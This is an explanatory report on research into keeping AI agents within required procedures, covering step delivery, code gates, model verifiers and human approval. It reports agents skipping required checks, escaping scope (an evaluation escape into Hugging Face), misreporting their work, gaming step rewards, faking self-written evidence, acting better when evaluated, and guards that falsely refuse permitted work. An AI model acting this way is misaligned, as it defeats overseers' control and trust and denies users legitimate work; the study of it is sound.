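Adherence rose for every model. Ungrounded correct answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of runs to 0.2–0.3%. The three stronger models also gave fewer correct answers overall, and all three drops are statistically significant.

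Ministral, the smallest model, gained 6.5 points in grounded success. Only about two of those points came from additional correct answers, and that increase could be chance. The rest came from cases that Ministral had previously got right without calling enough of the tools. That change would help a bank that has to prove it checked a customer, but would do little for a company that needs only the right answer.

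Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as putting the whole procedure in the prompt, and took longer by about the same factor, mainly because the harness resent the growing conversation at every step without prompt caching. Schabert and Peters calculate that when both models use step-by-step delivery, Kimi still costs about 3.5 times as much per grounded answer as Ministral. But Kimi doesn't need step-by-step delivery for accuracy. With the whole procedure in its prompt, Kimi costs only about 1.7 times as much as Ministral with step-by-step delivery, and its grounded success is 18 points higher.

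The method also made agents somewhat more predictable. On the dangerous-goods procedure, GLM 5's adherent runs followed six different sequences of tool calls when it received the whole text, but only one when it received the steps separately. Across all 12 domains, the share of adherent runs that followed the most common sequence rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, but the increase is statistically clear only for DeepSeek and GLM 5.

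### Right answers without the checks

Ungrounded answers were most common in a domain where the agent verifies the identity of business customers. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of correct answers were ungrounded, depending on the model. Schabert and Peters say that the agents used none of the prescribed tools in these cases. But their definition of an ungrounded answer also includes cases where the agent used some of the tools but fewer than half.

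Their counts show what happened to those answers. Each model attempted 90 tasks in each arrangement:

| Identity checks | Correct, whole procedure | Of these, grounded | Correct, step by step | Of these, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 28 | 39 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 37 | 54 | 54 |

Across the four models, correct answers reached without proper checks (ungrounded answers) fell from 112 to 3, but grounded correct answers rose by only 28. Most of the lost ungrounded answers were therefore replaced by wrong ones. DeepSeek's correct answers fell by more than half, and its grounded correct answers did not increase.

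A drop in correct answers can also come from a faulty benchmark. In a warehouse domain that Schabert and Peters excluded, the tool for checking barcodes contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 57% when given the whole procedure at once, because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result from the task's data. It scored 45% when given one step at a time, because it followed the tool as instructed. An agent that followed the tool and made no mistakes could have scored at most 59%.

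### Procedures that branch

The effect varied greatly between domains. Averaged over the four models, step-by-step delivery raised grounded success by 40 points on detecting faked web traffic and by 13 on patient intake. It lowered grounded success by 22 points on classifying videos and by 14 on one of the two procedures for detecting referral abuse. Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to branching, because an agent that sees only one step at a time can't look ahead to the alternatives.

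In one customer-service procedure, the step for considering escalation came before the step for checking whether the complaint was already resolved. In pilot runs, agents that received one step at a time chose escalation too early, and step-by-step delivery scored 14 points below the whole-text prompt. Another agent studied the step records and reversed the order in under a minute, which cut the gap to 4 points. The step records made the fault easy to find, but the fault probably did more damage when agents couldn't read the next branch.

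Schabert and Peters suggest that the server could choose the branch itself, based on the tool results. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested a system that does this. After each tool call, code evaluates the procedure's conditions, picks the next step, and replaces both the prompt and the list of available tools. They compared it with a prompt that contained the whole procedure, using 703 simulated customer-service conversations. A conversation scores zero if any tool call is missing, unnecessary or out of order, and otherwise scores the share of arguments that the agent got right. Arrows run from the whole-procedure prompt to the code-controlled system:

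| Average score | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | The customer lacks a required detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.33 → 0.82 | 0.26 → 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.23 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.35 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

When a conversation went smoothly, the two GPT models did no better with the code-controlled system than with the whole procedure in the prompt. With the procedure in the prompt, agents often carried on after a tool call failed or without a required detail, while the code-controlled system stopped them. This supports letting code choose the branch, but Balaji and colleagues didn't test a version in which code released the steps and the model chose between branches. The models they tested are also several generations old, and the researchers work for Observe.AI,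 which runs this system in its clients' call centres.

### How firm is the SOP-Bench result?

The measure of adherence is lenient because it is based only on which tools an agent called. An agent can pass even if it called them in the wrong order, gave them the wrong arguments or didn't use the results. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half, step-by-step delivery lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi.

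That reversal isn't conclusive either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. Inferring the list from successful runs of either method, whole-procedure prompts or step-by-step delivery, makes the other method look worse by a similar margin. The fall in ungrounded answers holds under every definition tested for Ministral, but not always for the stronger models.

The experiment also can't show that withholding later steps caused the improvement, because the step-by-step agents received shorter instructions and some extra advice, such as treating an empty tool result as a success. Schabert and Peters propose separating these effects by delivering the same short steps but letting the agent request any step.

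Rewriting the procedure seems to matter more than how the agent receives it. In a preliminary test on DeepSeek, grounded success was 60.6% with the original text in the prompt, 78.4% with the rewritten text in the prompt, and 77.8% with the rewritten text delivered step by step. But putting the rewritten text in the prompt also raised the share of correct answers that were ungrounded from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because clearer rules let the model work out some answers without calling the tools. Step-by-step delivery cut that share to 0.2%.

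Two other features of the study could favour the method. Schabert and Peters corrected the procedures using records from step-by-step pilot runs on the same tasks they later used for evaluation, but made no equivalent corrections from the whole-procedure runs. Schabert also works for Amazon, where SOP-Bench originated. A replication by an unconnected group would carry more weight, though the affiliation doesn't discredit the results, several of which are unfavourable to the method.

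### Gates on an airline's rules

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Vikas Reddy and colleagues tested gates on a different problem, silent failures. The airline tools in τ²-bench don't enforce the airline's policy, and in 78% of the tasks gpt-4o-mini failed, the database was wrong with no error message. An operator who read only the tool results and the agent's closing message would see no sign of the failure.

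They wrote four gates that check proposed changes against the database. To find false refusals, they compared each refused call with the benchmark's correct solution:

| The gate refuses | Refusals | Of these, calls that the correct solution makes |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 0 |
| Changing a record that the agent hasn't opened | 90 | 20 |
| Mispricing bags or removing them against policy | 42 | 40 |
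| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

About a fifth of the refusals were therefore wrong, including almost all of the baggage gate's. Even so, the four gates together produced the rise from 29.6% to 42.0% mentioned earlier, and the share of the 50 tasks that the agent passed in all five runs went from 8% to 26%.

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. Removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered success by 2 points, while removing any of the other three in the table raised success by 3 or 4 points. Removing the passenger gate appeared to help even though that gate made no false refusals, so differences of this size may be noise.

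The cancellation gate helped most on a task in which the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates passed all 16 runs because the cancellation gate checks the booking time in the database. Without gates, they passed at most 1 of 16. A more forceful prompt wouldn't help, because the agent already has the rule but accepts the false time.

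On the 26 tasks where a gate refused something, the success rate rose from 14% to 33%. On one task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same refusal and failed all five times. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports much higher success rates for another system of gates on the same benchmark. Among runs that included a refusal, agents succeeded in 52 of 68 airline runs and 108 of 131 retail runs, though some of those runs might have succeeded without the gates.

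Reddy and colleagues also found that gates raised the success rate of a stronger model, gpt-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%. They didn't repeat that test, and the gates made the agent do worse on three tasks. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error in one gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

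### How many violations get through

Reddy and colleagues count refused calls but don't give the rate of violations with and without gates. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured it for a system that turns a written policy into gates. They scored the changes that a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model made to the database, using a separate set of rules that they had written by hand:

| | Airline, no gates | Airline, gates | Retail, no gates | Retail, gates |
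|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes attempted or made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Runs passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs passed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The first row leaves out calls that the gates refused. Many of the violations were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed, so the rates depend on whether one "yes" can cover several changes. If it can, the rates without gates fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the gain in clean passes nearly disappears for retail but remains for the airline.

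The airline score can also rise because the agent does less. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, gates cut booking changes from 413 to 28 over 250 runs, while the pass rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. Since 117 runs passed and there were only 28 changes in total, at least 89 of the passing runs changed no booking. Doing nothing must be the right outcome on many of these tasks. A business where most customers ask for something they are entitled to would probably see a smaller gain.

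Yu, Kim and Choi also found false refusals that their hand-written scoring rules had missed. Under the airline's policy, passengers can't modify basic economy flights but can upgrade their cabin. The gate refused these upgrades, and the scoring rules contained the same mistake. So when the researchers replayed runs without gates, the scoring rules also rejected all 228 airline calls that the gates would have refused, including the valid upgrades.

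Another mistake was a draft rule that required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers. The rule would have halted every retail conversation. A program found and fixed the mistake by checking which tools could satisfy the rule.

### Where the two methods agree

Schabert and Peters, as well as Reddy and colleagues, found that agents can show the usual signs of success even when they have broken the procedure. The identity-check agents gave correct answers without doing the checks, and the airline agents finished jobs with no error after making forbidden changes.

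Both methods helped most where agents had followed the procedure poorly. Ministral had the lowest adherence and gained the most from separate steps, and the airline gains came mainly from tasks where a gate refused an action. Similarly, in the airline comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the gate helped the model that often broke the rules but made no measurable difference to the one that rarely did. In both studies, a mistake in the written procedure or the code affected every case it covered.

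Schabert and Peters measured whether agents completed all the required steps but didn't count forbidden actions, while Reddy and colleagues did the reverse. Neither study checked whether the agent's statements to the customer were true. Reddy and colleagues also didn't try stating the gated rules more forcefully in the prompt. Nor did they try returning a refusal without an explanation, so part of their gain may come from the information in the refusal.

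Neither study combined the two methods. For the coffee machine, a combined system could withhold the payment instruction until the server finds the supervisor's approval in the log, and use a gate to block the payment tool until then.

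## Which rules can code check, and which need a model or a person to judge?

A gate can check that the supervisor approved the $620 refund, because the approval tool records the charge, the amount and her answer, but it can't check whether she read the case before she clicked. How much a gate can guarantee depends on the evidence its guard needs, which may be a database field or somebody's opinion.

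| Evidence | Example from refunds | Example from coding | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | The order belongs to this customer | The change is in the project the user named | Code |
| Count | The shop has paid no earlier refund on this charge | Two colleagues have approved the change | Code |
| Test result | The identity service returned a match | The test program reported no failures | Code |
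| Content of a document | The customer's letter describes a fault, not a change of mind | The release notes mention every new feature | A model or a person |
| Adequacy | The evidence of damage is good enough | The tests would catch a serious mistake | A person or a model, and two people may disagree |

Code can check facts, counts and test results exactly, provided the agent can't write them itself. The share of rules that code can check varies between procedures. Kang and colleagues sorted the 28 requirements in τ²-bench's retail policy by hand. Fourteen depend only on an earlier tool result, such as an order's status, so ordinary code could probably check them. Thirteen depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to the listed details, and one depends on both. A shop can make some of the conversation-dependent rules checkable by changing its interface. For example,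 if the customer confirms with a button instead of a typed reply, the system can record her consent for code to check.

### Tested, passed, adequate

Suppose a coding agent has to fix the shop's refund program, which lets staff refund more than the customer paid. The team's rule is that nobody releases a change before testing it. A developer could write this rule as a guard in at least two ways.

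The rule "tests were run" is satisfied if the log contains the test command, even if ten tests failed. "Tests passed" is stricter because the test program must report no failures. But the agent can satisfy this rule by deleting the failing tests, or the tests may pass only because none of them tries a refund larger than the purchase price. The team wants adequate tests, meaning tests that would fail if the program were still wrong, but no field in the log records whether the tests are adequate.

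Code can check a small part of a test's adequacy. The harness can run the agent's new test on the old program, where it should fail, and then on the repaired one, where it should pass. Those two results show that the test detects this bug, but not that it would detect others.

### Four questions about a written rule

Huang and colleagues use four questions to decide whether a sentence in StateGate's prompt can become a gate:

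- Can a program decide whether the rule holds?
- Does following the rule leave lasting evidence?
- Does the rule apply across a boundary between stages?
- Would the gate preserve the rule's whole meaning if someone deleted the sentence?

If any answer is no, the sentence stays in the prompt. Here are the questions applied to four rules:

| Rule | Decidable? | Evidence? | Crosses stages? | Whole meaning kept? | Result |
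|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay a refund before a supervisor has approved it | Yes | The approval record | Yes, approval to payment | Yes | Gate |
| Release a change only after all tests have passed on it | Yes | The test program's result for that version | Yes, testing to release | Yes | Gate |
| Write adequate tests | No | | | | Prompt |
| Think of two other causes before blaming the customer for the damage | Yes, in principle | No, thinking leaves no record | | | Prompt |

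Code could check the last rule if a designer made the agent write down the two causes. But the agent could still decide first and invent the causes afterwards.

The third question is there because StateGate checks evidence only at the end of a stage, so a requirement that applies once mid-stage has to stay in the prompt. A harness that checks every call could enforce it. The fourth question matters because Huang and colleagues want to shorten the prompt as well as enforce its rules. A team that only wants enforcement can leave the rule in the prompt too, and probably should, since otherwise the agent may learn of it only when the gate refuses a call.

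In StateGate, rules that code can check take one of four forms: a field has a required value, the job is in a permitted state, a count reaches a threshold, or a tool is on the allowed list. Huang and colleagues claim that every hard rule fits one of these forms, but they don't prove it. Counts need the most care because a high file count can hide how little work the agent did on the files, as happened in their trial.

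### A model judges and code opens the tool

Rules about the conversation can still control a tool if a model judges whether they are met, as in PolicyGuide. GPT-5.4 turns a company's policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition (the airline's graph has 158 nodes). Before the agent answers a customer's message, a second model, the verifier, starts from the last recorded step and judges whether the conversation and the tool results satisfy that step's condition. It continues until a condition isn't satisfied, and the agent gets that step as its next instruction. When the verifier reaches a step that permits a change to the customer's account, it names the tool for that change. Code then checks the name against a fixed list and enables the tool.

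The code can therefore confirm that the verifier authorised the payment, but not that the verifier was right. If a customer writes "fine, but is there a fee?" and the verifier takes this as consent, the code lets the agent use the payment tool. In the experiments, the verifier was always the same model as the agent or one from the same family, so it may well have misread some messages in the same way as the agent.

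Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, in which a model reads the conversation only when the agent tries to change an account. GPT-5.4 was both agent and verifier, and the figures are pass^4:

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

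PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard is statistically clear only in telecom, where many procedures involve no account change. On airline tasks where the agent should refuse the customer's request, PolicyGuard succeeded in all four runs on every task, and PolicyGuide did so on 92% of tasks. So a check at the moment of a change seems to be enough when the rule concerns only that change.

Both the graph and the separate verifier mattered. On 40 telecom tasks, the unguarded agent scored 25%. It scored 32.5% with the graph in its own prompt, and 35% when a verifier worked from the policy's original text. It scored 67.5% with the verifier and the graph together.

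PolicyGuide also made the agent harder to deceive. On 20 airline tasks in which customers invented facts to get a forbidden change, the customers succeeded in 8.7% of runs with PolicyGuide and 20% without a guard. This is probably because the verifier relies on tool results to determine eligibility.

However, the verifier missed many departures from the procedure. Two of the researchers separately worked out the order of steps the telecom policy requires, then agreed on a scoring guide. PolicyGuide reached the correct result in 142 of 160 runs, but followed every required step in only 90 of those. The unguarded agent reached the correct result in 79 runs and followed every required step in 28 of those. In 10 of PolicyGuide's 18 failures, the verifier had the customer transferred to a human although the policy offered a repair.

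The gate is also only advisory. In a stress test that forced the agent to repeat refused changes ten times each, all 130 repeats ran. If the verifier crashes, the agent carries on without it. The verifier adds $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation, and tasks take more than five times as long. Kang and colleagues advise against relying on PolicyGuide alone for high-stakes actions. They suggest having the gate refuse repeated attempts and moving the rules that code can express into code. For the coffee machine, the model would then judge whether the customer agreed to the refund, code would look up the supervisor's approval, and the payment would need both checks to pass.

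### Models trained to judge

DynaGuard, one of the guards that *MENTOR* tested, leaves the whole judgement to a model, which returns pass or fail and can explain a failure. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025, *DynaGuard*) trained it mainly to judge what chatbots write. When a small model, Ministral 8B, used DynaGuard's explanations to rewrite its faulty answers on an instruction-following test, its score rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

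An agent's log of tool calls is harder for DynaGuard to judge. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, retested it alongside GPT-5.2 and a guard of their own, which they had trained on agents' records. Half of the 1,000 test records contained a violation, so guessing would score about 50%. The last two columns follow from their published precision and recall:

| | Accuracy on DynaGuard's own test | Accuracy on agent records | Violations missed in agent records | Compliant agent records flagged |
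|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B | 80.1% | 64.1% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 76.1% | 6% | 42% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 76.8% | 89.5% | 18% | 3% |

DynaGuard's false alarms are consistent with the results in *MENTOR*, where it blocked harmless lookups until the agent stalled. AdaGuard looks much better, but Feng and colleagues built its test and training records the same way, and DynaGuard outperforms it on DynaGuard's own test.

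Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem when violations are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 records contain a violation, AdaGuard would catch about 16 of them but also flag about 31 compliant records. If it were used as a gate, about two of every three records it blocked would be compliant.

Models probably judge more reliably when asked narrow questions. To label their training data, Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o check one rule at a time, because they consider general-purpose models most reliable that way. PolicyGuide's verifier likewise judges one condition before moving to the next.

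### A person as the gate

Feng and colleagues recommend human review for consequential decisions. The software treats a person's approval like any other stored fact and opens the gate once the approval is recorded. The amount of protection this gives depends on how the person decides.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which included emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The job required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

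The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that overreached. People in the third group first wrote their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

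| | Approve every action | A model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They blocked about 20 points less than the group that had to approve each action, and that difference is statistically reliable. Their difference from the model-review group isn't reliable after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but leaving them out gives a similar result.

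Participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the participant approved them when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information. That choice would not have hindered the job, which didn't require any private information, but participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule.

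The approval rate among rule-writers was high partly because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category wasn't asked about it. This can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less, and the study doesn't identify the reason. Rule-writing cut the prompts by 40% compared with approving every action, but it didn't reliably save time. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

Approving an overreaching action isn't always a mistake. A traveller may be glad of the $12 insurance that the assistant suggests, and she has the right to expand her own request. The refund agent's supervisor has less freedom because she must apply the shop's policy. These percentages therefore don't predict how often she would wrongly approve a refund. The participants also had no real money or data at risk. But the study shows that a human gate may not keep an agent to the original request, even when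 the person sees every action.

### Do people tire of approving?

A human gate gets weaker with use if people start approving requests out of habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

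These are mainly people's own accounts, and they don't measure how errors increase with the number of prompts. Yan's results don't show fatigue, since the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreaching actions, but two minutes of decisions is too short to tire anyone much. The Singapore report cites Anthropic measurements in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted their agents more often, so they may have been supervising differently rather than less.

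Yan suggests a feature in which the software notices repeated approvals and proposes a standing rule for the user to confirm. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so it doesn't show that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

Some approval prompts also give the user too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 problem reports. Of those, 80 involved actions that were approved automatically, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't tell the user what the command would do. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that the approval screen show where an action came from, so the user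 can check it against earlier events.

A company can also test its reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The shop could occasionally put an ineligible refund in the supervisor's queue, with the payment switched off. The paper also recommends choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from an approval.

### Evidence without the work

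If a gate requires evidence that the agent writes itself, the agent can write it without doing the work. For example, it can write an inspection report without inspecting anything. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a model that receives a list of missing items may just produce text that fits the list.

The usual way to verify that an agent completed a step is to require a record from the system that ran it. For example, the harness runs the tests itself and stores the result with the exact version of the code tested, so the agent can't report a pass that never happened or reuse one from an earlier version.

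Code can confirm that a step ran, but the agent may still have controlled what went into it, for example by writing the tests that passed. The team can make a meaningless pass harder to get by keeping a second set of tests that the agent can't read or edit. Work such as a security audit may have no such tests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that StateGate can make an agent open the source code and write an analysis, but can't make the analysis correct. They suggest having a second model challenge the first one's conclusions, but the result would still depend on a model's judgement.

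The supervisor's approval has the same weakness if she sees only the agent's summary. The agent could report that the coffee machine arrived broken when the customer had written that she no longer wanted it. The supervisor's approval would be genuine, so the gate would open. To prevent this, the approval screen should show the customer's original message and the order from the shop's own database.

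## Would better training make external enforcement unnecessary?

A payment gate can't stop the refund agent from giving the supervisor an inaccurate account of the customer's letter, but a model trained to report accurately wouldn't do that. Training can affect what the model tells people, whether it skips steps, and what it does in situations that no gate covers. If training worked well enough, the shop might not need gates.

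Some evidence already suggests that it might. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the strongest model obeyed every directive not to act, and reasoning made directives as effective as the gate. The gate also had no measurable effect on an airline agent that rarely broke the rules.

Gates also become less useful as models improve. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payment requests, 1% of them too early, and the gate blocks all the early requests but also 0.2% of the valid ones. It stops 100 early payments and about 20 valid ones. If training cuts the share of early requests to 0.01%, the same gate stops one early payment and still blocks about 20 valid ones.

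### What a clean record can show

The model that obeyed every directive, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did so 180 times. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^180

The chance of seeing no lapses stays above 5% until the true lapse rate, p, reaches about 1.7%, so the record is compatible with one lapse in every 60 cases. A shop that needs to rule out more than one lapse in 10,000 would need about 30,000 trials without a lapse. It would also have to make the trials resemble its real cases and repeat them for each new model version.

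Whether a rare lapse matters depends on how much harm it does. An unapproved refund to a customer who was owed the money costs the shop little, whereas a single deletion took PocketOS offline for more than a day. When a lapse can do that much damage and a few lines of code can guard against it, there is still reason to add a gate, even if the model is very reliable.

### One specification, three uses

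Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, used the same formal rules to score an agent's runs, to block its calls and to train a model. Their language extends temporal logic with values taken from the log, so a rule can require, for example, that the agent eventually write back every file it reads. The score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

Rules about the overall order of calls have a weight of 4, and rules about exact arguments have a weight of 1. The lower weight keeps one early arithmetic slip, which makes every later value wrong, from ruining the score. A score of 0.9 means that the agent satisfied 90% of the rules by weight, not that 90% of runs were free of violations.

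The benchmark has 12 procedural patterns, such as loops, branches and lists whose items all need the same treatment. In one procedure, the agent calls a tool with 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds even results once and odd results twice, and stops when the total reaches a target. The tools do fixed integer arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so the model can't guess the procedure from them. Correct runs take between 2 and 50 calls.

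Elkoussy and Perez tested two kinds of enforcement. "Block-and-warn" refuses a forbidden call but runs it if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged, so it is advisory. "Soft-block" never runs the call and ends the job after three violations of the same rule. Each model made 360 runs in each arrangement:

| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct answers, no enforcement |
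|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% | 50.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 98.9% |

Block-and-warn helped the five least compliant models and slightly hurt the other two. Across all seven, it raised average compliance by 9 points but correct answers by only 1.9. Soft-block lowered average compliance by almost 2 points. Elkoussy and Perez blame the forced endings, which leave an agent no chance to recover from its mistakes.

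The last column suggests that a capable model won't necessarily follow the required procedure. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always got the right answer, but it met only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some of these violations may come from agents requesting several calls at once that the procedure lists in sequence. Requesting calls together is harmless in arithmetic, but not when the calls are for approval and payment.

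### Training on the score

For the training experiment, Elkoussy and Perez used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It attempted 300 short exercises 16 times each, and the training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Half of the reward was the compliance score, a quarter was for a correct answer, and a quarter was for similarity to a reference sequence of calls. Arrows run from the model before training to the model after it:

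| Test set | Compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training patterns with new numbers (83 tasks) | 56.4% → 85.0% | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Training patterns, some with an added call (100) | 61.9% → 76.9% | 12.0% → 46.0% |
| Two patterns left out of training (39) | 62.8% → 80.3% | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Training patterns with unfamiliar tool names (39) | 64.7% → 77.2% | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360) | 56.2% → 77.5% | 13.4% → 57.2% |
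| Part of the benchmark with no counterpart in training | 60.6% → 72.4% | 13.3% → 46.7% |

The improvement carried over to procedures the model hadn't practised. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model complied about as well as the untrained Gemma 4 31B. On the full benchmark, part of the gain came from the model no longer looping, since the average run fell from 50.5 calls to 9.1. But compliance also rose on the smaller test sets, where run lengths barely changed.

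Every test used the same kind of arithmetic tools, with no customer pressing for an exception and no shortcut to a tempting result. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one model, and they say it's unclear whether the method works on larger ones. Their main results don't include a model trained on correct answers alone, so it's unknown how much the compliance score contributed. The trained model still got every answer wrong on a pattern that combines nested loops with branches.

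Using one specification for the training, the gate and the score keeps them consistent, but they then share its mistakes. If the shop's refund rule accidentally allowed a second payment after one approval, training wouldn't discourage that payment, the gate would let it through, and the score would count the run as compliant.

### When rewarding steps backfires

Rewarding individual steps can also teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose the refund agent earns one point for each successful call and may make up to ten calls. It would earn four points by following the procedure, but ten by repeating the identity check ten times.

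*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when this happens. Training adds up the step rewards r from the current step t onwards, usually giving later ones less weight through a discount β:

R = r_t + β r_{t+1} + β² r_{t+2} + …

Training on R is guaranteed to preserve the best final outcome only if every action with the highest expected R is also among the best actions for that outcome at every point in the job. The repeated identity check does not meet this condition.

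One remedy, called potential-based shaping, rewards changes in a measure of progress, such as the number of different steps completed, so repeating a check earns nothing. Shaping doesn't change which actions are best under the outcome reward. If that reward depends only on whether the customer received $620, paying without approval is already among the best actions and remains so. Compliance therefore has to be part of the outcome reward. AgentLTL's reward meets this requirement because it scores the whole run, and its rules specify how many times the agent should call each tool.

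A badly chosen rule can still reward doing nothing. Elkoussy and Perez used questions about 16 code repositories to test a rule that every name or number in an answer must appear in some tool result. A refusal contains nothing to check, so it passes. When the prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only from retrieved evidence, correct answers that passed the rule rose from 0% to 3.4%, but incorrect answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. Most of the additional passes were refusals. A model trained on this rule alone could learn to refuse everything.

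*PRO-CUA* (2026) trained agents that operate a computer, with a separate model grading each proposed step. This let the agents learn from failed runs as well as successful ones, and they did better on three web benchmarks than agents trained by two older methods. But better performance on web tasks doesn't establish that an agent will follow a rule that slows it down, either on those tasks or in other kinds of work.

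### OpenAI's models and authorised scope

OpenAI has tried to train its commercial models to stay within what a user authorised. This became urgent after July 2026, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

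OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, compares Astra with Sol more broadly, using a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, a large improvement that still did not eliminate the flags.

There are also reasons to doubt the 0%. The news site Transformer points out that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may behave better in tests than in real use. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Astra therefore looked much better than its predecessor in one test of staying within scope and worse in another. Both tests concern hacking, so neither predicts how often Astra would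 pay an unapproved refund.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a step back. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes carried on without asking for permission and misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. Training an agent to finish more tasks may therefore also make it more likely to ignore limits.

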